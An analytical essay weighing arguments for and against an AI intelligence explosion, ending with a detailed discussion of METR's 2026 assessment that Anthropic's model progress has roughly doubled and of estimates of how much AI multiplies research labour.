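In his short positive case for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers argues that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing was only a little more talented at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

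Thorstad (2024) makes two criticisms of this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Second, intelligence is different from a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. One could add that Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so they were never part of a series in which each machine designs a better one.

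Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that believers in an explosion have underestimated how much growth they need. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, which is hardly an explosion. Bostrom's model instead has intelligence double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reach infinity at 18. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and he gives four further reasons for doubt:

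- **Ideas get harder to find.** Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. This is a property of the problem, so AI researchers would face it too.
- **One bottleneck is enough.** By Amdahl's law, a few parts that can't be made faster limit the speed of a whole algorithm. Better hardware also requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power, all of which takes time.
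- **Physics sets limits.** The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **More computing brings modest gains.** Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

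Thorstad's arguments about ideas getting harder to find and about linear gains in test scores are weaker than they look. His main example of the first in computing is the chip industry, but its *r* of about 5 is well above the threshold for acceleration. Linear gains in test scores can also be compatible with acceleration, if each extra point multiplies research output. His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, and the dispute about experimental compute is largely about whether that argument applies to AI.

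Tom Davidson and a philosopher co-author reply to critics of this kind in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. That seems a fair answer to the demand for extraordinary evidence. Research that ran ten times faster for three years would bring thirty years of progress, without requiring growth to continue through many thousandfold gains. The reply doesn't defend the claim that AI would end up as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

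The model assumes that doubling the effective computing power available for AI researchers doubles the research effort. A reader objected that copies of one system, unlike new human employees, bring no new ideas or training. The co-author replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that hires more engineers has to accept people less and less talented than Ava, but copies of her would be as talented as she is and could retrain. The reader agreed that the first few Avas would help a great deal, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. Developers could give the copies different instructions or training, though it is unclear how much variety that would restore.

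### Four times the brain in five million years

Yudkowsky uses natural selection, which produced a series of increasingly intelligent minds, as evidence about returns. Our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold in five million years. Some sceptics believe that each equal step in intelligence takes several times as much hardware as the last. If that were true of brains, the steps from ape to human might have needed a brain a hundred times larger, but two doublings were enough. Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the gain in intelligence. He reasons that an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so humans would have evolved much sooner if a scaled-up ape brain had been sufficient.

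He also argues that because brains grew, better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system. Brains would then have shrunk as they became more efficient. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency leads to greater use. For example, people may spend more on lighting once lamps become more efficient.

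"Valuable" here means valuable for having surviving children. For a larger brain to be valuable in this sense, it has to improve thinking (the cognitive return), and better thinking has to lead to more descendants (the fitness return). A high cognitive return can come with a low fitness return. For example, John von Neumann had one child, though many colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met.

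Human brains have stopped growing, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than ours. Perhaps extra brain tissue no longer improved thinking, which would be discouraging for AI progress. Or perhaps cleverer people no longer had more children, or babies with larger heads were too dangerous to deliver, neither of which would limit an AI system. We can't determine from fossils which explanation is right.

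We can learn very little about a brain ten times larger than normal by comparing living people, because nobody has one. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, so differences in size account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, and some of that may be due to childhood nutrition or disease. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average, and they aren't superintelligent. Von Neumann's brain was nowhere near twice the normal size, but he achieved far more than twice as much as a typical scientist, and Yudkowsky infers that something other than size can make an enormous difference to research.

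### Did selection have to work harder?

If improvements had become steadily harder to find, each stage of human evolution should have taken much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, where progress looks steady or slightly accelerating. A critic could answer that selection for intelligence became much stronger as people began to compete mainly with their brains. Improvements could then have become harder to find even though progress stayed steady, much as Moore's law held while the number of chip researchers grew.

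His answer uses a standard result from genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage *s*, so that *s* = 0.03 means 3 per cent more surviving offspring than average. In a population of *N*,

chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations this takes ≈ 2 × ln(*N*) / *s*.

A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage in a population of half a million has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 875 generations to do so. If the advantage were only 0.3 per cent, the chance would be 0.6 per cent and the spread would take 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. So if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen sharply, evolution would nearly have stopped. It didn't, so individual improvements must have kept bringing sizeable benefits.

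Those benefits are gains in fitness. If everyone wanted to marry the cleverest person in the group, a tiny gain in intelligence could lead to many more descendants, so cognitive returns could have shrunk without slowing evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of sexual selection would weaken his case.

Another objection is that Earth may have been very lucky. Intelligence might almost never evolve, and only planets where it did have observers to study the question. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes far longer than that on average, the few who succeed will have spent roughly equal time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another. A smooth evolutionary history therefore doesn't prove that the steps were easy. But very hard steps should be spread across the whole history of life, and the last few million years are probably too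 short to contain one, so the argument about apes and humans mostly survives this objection.

The evolutionary record makes a steep barrier just below human intelligence unlikely. Natural selection has no foresight, and it can hardly ever produce something like a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is no use to an animal. Engineers can plan past useless intermediate stages, so most of the route to human intelligence should be easier for them than it was for evolution.

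The record of human brain evolution is much weaker evidence about gains beyond human intelligence than about gains up to it. The record ends with modern humans and covers only two doublings of brain size, whereas AI developers increased training compute more than a thousandfold in five years. The gains also came from an outside process, evolution, rather than from early humans using better brains to redesign the next ones.

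### Gains that happen only once

Better brains may be why people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. But there are also far more people than chimpanzees, and language lets people pass on what they learn. If population and language explain most of the difference, humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, and an AI system with a still better brain might not pull ahead of us in the same way.

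Yudkowsky works through this objection as a dialogue, which goes roughly like this:

1. **Reply:** Language is useful only to a brain that can learn from it. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still never understand linear algebra.
2. **Objection:** Even so, no single brain discovered electricity and everything that followed from it. The gain came from accumulating knowledge, which people can already do.
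3. **Reply:** They may do it very badly. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could share thoughts directly would accumulate knowledge far better, so humans might be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold.
4. **Objection:** The first 1 per cent may matter most. A thousand people who can share a little could outdo a hundred million who can't share at all, but a thousand perfect sharers might not outdo a hundred million who share a little.
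5. **Reply:** Then why did the printing press, which merely improved on writing, come before such enormous progress?

The fourth step depends on how knowledge accumulates. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. Over time, the total approaches 1 / (1 − share).

| Share passed on | Knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
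| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

In this model, the first half of the improvement only doubles the total, and the last few per cent matter most. Other models would give the opposite result, so critics can't assume that the best gains have already happened. The printing press is only one example, and historians can point to other causes of the progress that followed it.

A similar argument relies on Egan's "General Intelligence Theorem" and treats generality as a threshold that humans have already crossed. This is less convincing, since some people never manage to learn linear algebra. Its best support is that every future technology we can imagine seems understandable to humans, but we wouldn't be able to imagine a technology that we couldn't understand.

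The warning against using the gap between chimpanzees and humans to predict the gap between humans and AI still holds. But the further claim that no large thresholds remain fails, because AI systems can already copy a learned skill exactly into thousands of other systems, which no human can do.

Recent AI does provide a good example of a one-time gain, though. Bostrom suggested that an AI trained on a small database might improve rapidly if it read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answered that such a gain was plausible but wouldn't keep an explosion going. Developers have since trained models on trillions of words, and much of what the models can do comes from what people had already written down. That gain is available only once, so further progress has to come from new data, better methods, or what AI systems discover for themselves.

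### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", that intelligence depends on more than the brain. A mind develops in a body, an environment and a culture, and most of what people can do relies on tools, books and institutions that others created. Improving only the brain would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does little for a factory whose other machines stay the same. Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly live ordinary lives, and that no human brain has ever designed a mind greater than itself. He says civilisation does improve itself, but science has progressed at a roughly steady pace even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

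An experiment from 1931 shows that what an animal learns depends on its brain as well as its upbringing. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, in their home for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned several household skills sooner than the boy did, but never learned to speak. High-IQ people are a poor guide to what a very different brain could do, because their brains are all nearly the same size, speed and design.

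Chollet's point about civilisation is a weaker objection now that language models learn from so much of its writing and can use its software. The loop in an AI company also includes thousands of agents, human staff, chips and experiments, so the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on one isolated mind improving itself. The steady pace of science came from researchers who couldn't upgrade their own brains. Chollet's point about surroundings still applies wherever an AI system lacks a good place to learn, such as a field where every test takes a year.

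### The complexity brake

In a 2011 essay, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" on progress. They argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more complicated it turns out to be, and the harder further progress becomes. People who make this argument sometimes add that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but patent counts are poor evidence because they give equal weight to a new kind of button and the transistor.

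Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts Allen was criticising, replied that the brain can't be endlessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it would fit into about 50 million bytes after compression. A better reply is that developers have since made rapid progress without the deep scientific understanding of human thought that Allen expected AI to need. They did so by training large networks whose inner workings they barely understood.

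Progress may now be limited by engineering rather than science. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues this in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He says an intelligence explosion requires a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks AI will become central to AI research, but he expects friction to prevent the loop from meeting any of these conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

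Lambert describes three kinds of friction:

- **Narrow targets.** Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and he puts more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.
- **Too many agents.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of useful tasks for three hundred. Agents built on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions.
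- **Resources and politics.** Managers decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems working alone.

The second friction has already weakened a little. When Anthropic repeated its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a lead agent directed 999 others, so researchers didn't have to invent tasks for them. Lambert predicted that AI systems would take over this job but expected them to run into the same difficulty. They may well do so in research that, unlike the proof, can't be divided in advance. The first friction is harder to dismiss because a method that improves one score can damage another ability that nobody measured.

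A feedback loop can continue despite losses to friction. If each improvement would lead to 1.5 more without friction, and friction wastes 20 per cent of those, 1.2 remain and progress still accelerates. If friction wastes 40 per cent, only 0.9 remain and progress fades. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, and to expect them to grow as companies add more agents, but he doesn't estimate their size. His forecast of linear progress also depends on the scale used to measure progress.

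### How high is the ceiling?

All growth stops eventually, and Ord lists several limits that an intelligence explosion could reach. Some would be much harder to raise than others.

| Ceiling | Why it exists | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments, and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead | nothing |
| Physical resources | The solar system has one star | expansion to other stars, which is very slow |
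| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | a new kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste much of its computing power | a different approach to AI |
| Training data | Much knowledge has never been written down | experiments and practice in the world |
| The first system | Its own design may limit what it can build | starting again from another design |

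Ord points out that progress could stop long before the first of these limits, which is often the only one people consider when they imagine the end of an explosion. He adds that two explosions could stop at different levels. A system held back by its type of algorithm might be superb at everything it could practise with automatic checking and no better than a person at the rest.

It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were close to the highest level possible. Chalmers notes that evolution would have had to reach the limit only recently, and Yudkowsky points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. In chess, programs far surpassed the best human players while using much less computation than a brain is thought to perform. But some tasks leave little room for improvement. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence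 could only draw against someone who had.

If AI ability had a low ceiling, progress might already be visibly slowing. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the distance to the limit has been covered. If the limit were one and a half times human ability, growth would have dropped to a third of its original rate by the time AI reached the human level. If the limit were a thousand times human ability, growth would have dropped by only 0.1 per cent. The ECI has risen faster since 2024 than before, which is evidence against a ceiling close to present levels on the abilities it tests. But a shortage of training data could slow progress more suddenly than this curve suggests, and the tests may leave out the ability that stops improving first.

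Forecasters have also predicted a slowdown too early. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to the history of complexity in the universe and concluded that growth in complexity had peaked around 1990. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is low or high, so forecasters can seldom estimate the ceiling from early data.

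Even if AI intelligence reached a ceiling at the level of the best human researchers, progress could still accelerate a great deal, because companies could run such systems faster and in larger numbers. Progress would then depend on how well copies work together and how long they wait for experiments. Chalmers similarly argues that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. If the ceiling were far above human ability, AI systems could also find methods that no number of human-level researchers would have thought of, including new kinds of algorithm or hardware that raise the lower ceilings in the table.

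## How strong is the feedback loop inside AI companies?

Most estimates of the feedback loop rest on historical trends or on researchers' guesses about companies staffed by AI. In 2026 Anthropic provided more direct evidence. It published figures on how much its employees get done with AI and let outside evaluators study its internal data on how fast its models improve.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

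METR reports its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

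METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
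| The same, allowing for errors in the scores (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other statistical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the second row understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of models and statistical method. One such choice is the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The tests are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's models.

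METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so a comparison that includes the rivals would understate its progress.

Progress may instead have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but the data would also fit a jump followed by a milder acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph that way and found a new pace of 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

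Most of the METR team settled on "about twice". They relied partly on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for a future model, and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

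Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. It helps that METR's staff hadn't expected this result, as Mowshowitz notes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also offered one team member a job before or during the work. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their contribution.

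Anthropic had put the speed-up slightly lower. According to Brinsa, the company estimated it at less than 2x in its public risk report in August, but in the confidential version it gave a central estimate just below 2x and said the real figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's main indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

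### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this share very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on it. If that share is right and progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

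The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more experiments. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Another explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI and so got the same speed-up later. nostalgebraist adds that if coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once.

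METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI became the main cause during 2026. The public scores can't confirm this, because a late switch to reinforcement learning and growing help from AI would both produce a lasting change in slope at about the same time. The evidence that persuaded METR is redacted.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

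Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two.

**Algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.** Overall progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add 7.5 points a year to Anthropic's score, for a total of 15. If the total doubles to 30 and compute still adds 7.5, algorithms have to add 22.5, three times as much. If algorithms had contributed 10 of the original 15 points, they would have to add 25, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

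**Labour must be worth four to nine times as much to double or triple the pace of algorithmic progress.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experiments, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.

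**The figure has to keep rising.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. To keep them improving twice as fast, it has to rise ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips still only triple it, so AI has to triple it again each year. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must be multiplying the value of labour by perhaps 10.

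She calls the last number very uncertain, and the second step is the most fragile. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions about labour and experiments.

| How labour and experiments combine | Labour needed for twice the algorithmic progress | For three times |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labour has half the weight | 4 times | 9 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, labour has a third of the weight | 8 times | 27 times |
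| Elasticity of substitution of 0.71, equal weights | 5 times | 23 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | impossible | impossible |

So if experiments limit progress more than Cotra assumes, AI must be helping researchers even more than she thinks, or something other than AI must have caused part of the speed-up. The first explanation soon becomes hard to believe, because a 27-fold gain would mean researchers do a month's work in a little over a day.

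To explain what a tenfold gain means, Cotra imagines every researcher at Anthropic inside a bubble where time runs ten times faster than outside, so they think, read, talk and type ten times faster. This is a much larger gain than having ten times as many colleagues, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

The imagined bubble in which people at Anthropic think ten times faster is only a way of expressing the size of the gain. Nobody has measured a speedup like that in anyone's thinking, and the models don't run ten times faster than before. In practice, AI does some tasks hundreds of times faster than a person would and barely helps with others. Experiments are outside the bubble, so they take as long as before.

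By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain also requires speeding up at least nine-tenths of the researchers' original work. That is hard to achieve while a company's staff still choose the problems, judge the results and attend meetings.

Cotra thinks the gain could compound quickly, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

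### Eight times as much code

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system in October 2026, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains earlier and more careful figures. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's software stayed level from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen eightfold, and Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added in May. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes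 the true figure was somewhat lower, and says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The company's other tests show large gains on work with a fixed goal. In one, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

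The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. This suggests that newer models are getting better at this kind of decision. It doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

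Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose they used to split their time evenly between code and everything else, and that both matter equally under the Cobb–Douglas formula. If AI helps only with the code, a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result changes little if the formula is wrong about how well code replaces other work. If extra code were of little use without extra thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would have to make coding at least twenty times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That speedup would free most of their coding time for other work. If code could easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and AI would need to make coding only about four times faster for them to produce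 that much.

Kwa's figure depends much more on whether the new code is as good as the old. AI systems tend to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research to 2.1-fold. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has little value, as one of Kwa's colleagues suggested, the gain is only about 1.6-fold. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5-fold.

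The second problem, code of little value, probably applies to other examples too. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody at Anthropic had thought the job worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes helped the company, but they were probably worth much less than four years of engineering.

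Reversing Cotra's first two steps shows what each figure would mean for overall progress. The last column shows the results if algorithms contributed between half and two thirds of earlier progress, without accounting for easy ideas running out.

| Evidence | Gain in labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output, adjusted for wordiness | 2.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
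| Code output, unadjusted | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Emoji polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Only the emoji polls support a full doubling. The code figures are several months older, were rising quickly, and leave out help with tasks other than coding. The gain in October was therefore probably larger than the first two rows imply. Still, the code figures fit an overall speed-up nearer the bottom of METR's range than the middle.

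People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the same METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They were new to the tools, which are now out of date, so AI probably does save time today, but the trial shows how wrong a sincere estimate can be. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey for this reason, and because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the staff's twelvefold figure is therefore weak evidence for either.

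### Fifteen per cent a point

A tenfold gain in labour doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. That depends on whether each improvement in the models helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues, who put the break-even point at about 15 per cent more research for each ECI point, get it by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

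The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three quantities is above 1. They set the return to research, *r*, at 1 and base the third quantity on the historical link between training compute and ECI scores. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) has added about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms do the same. The second quantity must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

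Their example is Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If staff had since become four times as productive, as those at Anthropic reported in spring 2026, each point would have added about 9 per cent to their productivity, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is too high as an average, because staff probably overestimate their gains and labour is only part of research. But they also expect the gain from each point to be growing, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 did, while GPT-2 brought no similar improvement over GPT-1.

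Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September 2026, he says the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Both estimates predate METR's assessment, so the calculation is worth repeating with Cotra's number. Suppose AI multiplied the value of Anthropic's labour by 10 while the company's score rose by 29 points. Each point would then have added about 8 per cent to labour, much the same as before. If research effort rises only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's argument, each point would have added about 4 per cent to research, and the loop would need to be nearly four times stronger. Any help that staff already had from AI in October 2025 would lower these figures further.

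This arithmetic is rough, since Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch AI's and a yearly average could hide a late rise. But it shows that someone can accept METR's doubling and Cotra's tenfold gain and still think the loop is too weak to sustain itself. AI could have given research a large boost this year, and the next boost could be smaller.

The break-even value is uncertain, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how fast algorithms improve. If research effort triples every year, the break-even value changes as follows.

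| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Break-even gain in research per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a gain of 8 or 9 per cent a point would be enough, provided all of it carried over to research as a whole. A gain of 4 per cent would be too small in every row. So the dispute depends on two numbers that Anthropic could estimate from its own records: how fast its algorithms improve, and how much research it gains from extra labour when experiments stay limited. METR saw estimates of the first number, and Anthropic redacted them.

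### What METR's report changes

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often conflate. He sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he changes his mind only moderately about whether progress will keep accelerating after that. He divides the feedback loop into three stages.

| Stage of the loop | Davidson's view after METR's report |
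|---|---|
| A more capable model provides more research labour | much stronger than he thought |
| More labour produces more research effort overall | slightly stronger |
| More research effort produces a more capable model | a bit stronger |

On the first stage, he thinks labour has grown very quickly for a period when scores rose by only two years' worth of ordinary progress. METR published no measurement of labour, so he is relying on the same kind of inference as Cotra.

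The second stage raises the old question of whether a shortage of experiments holds back fast thinkers. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra thinking achieves almost nothing by itself. For instance, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights would cap algorithmic progress at twice its old pace, and Cotra's first step suggests that Anthropic may already have passed that. Davidson finds a milder bottleneck more plausible, one that would limit research to several times its present pace. A doubling is too small to test that limit. It also can't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, which matters because many of the best methods may work only in larger and larger runs.

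If Anthropic's progress doubled with little extra labour from AI or anyone else, research must have become more productive for some other reason, unless computing power for experiments also grew faster. That would make the third stage of the loop stronger than it seemed. This could still fit nostalgebraist's account, because a late switch to reinforcement learning could raise the return to research for a year or two, until Anthropic had used up the easy gains, whereas an intelligence explosion needs high returns that last.

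Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but could still go either way.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up again over the next year. METR isn't confident of this, and its analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

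The cost of running the AI systems may also become a limit. On dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the company's researchers who used the most tokens were each using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. At public prices, that is nearly $2 million over a working year. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects that it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, unless researchers find ways to get the same work from fewer tokens.
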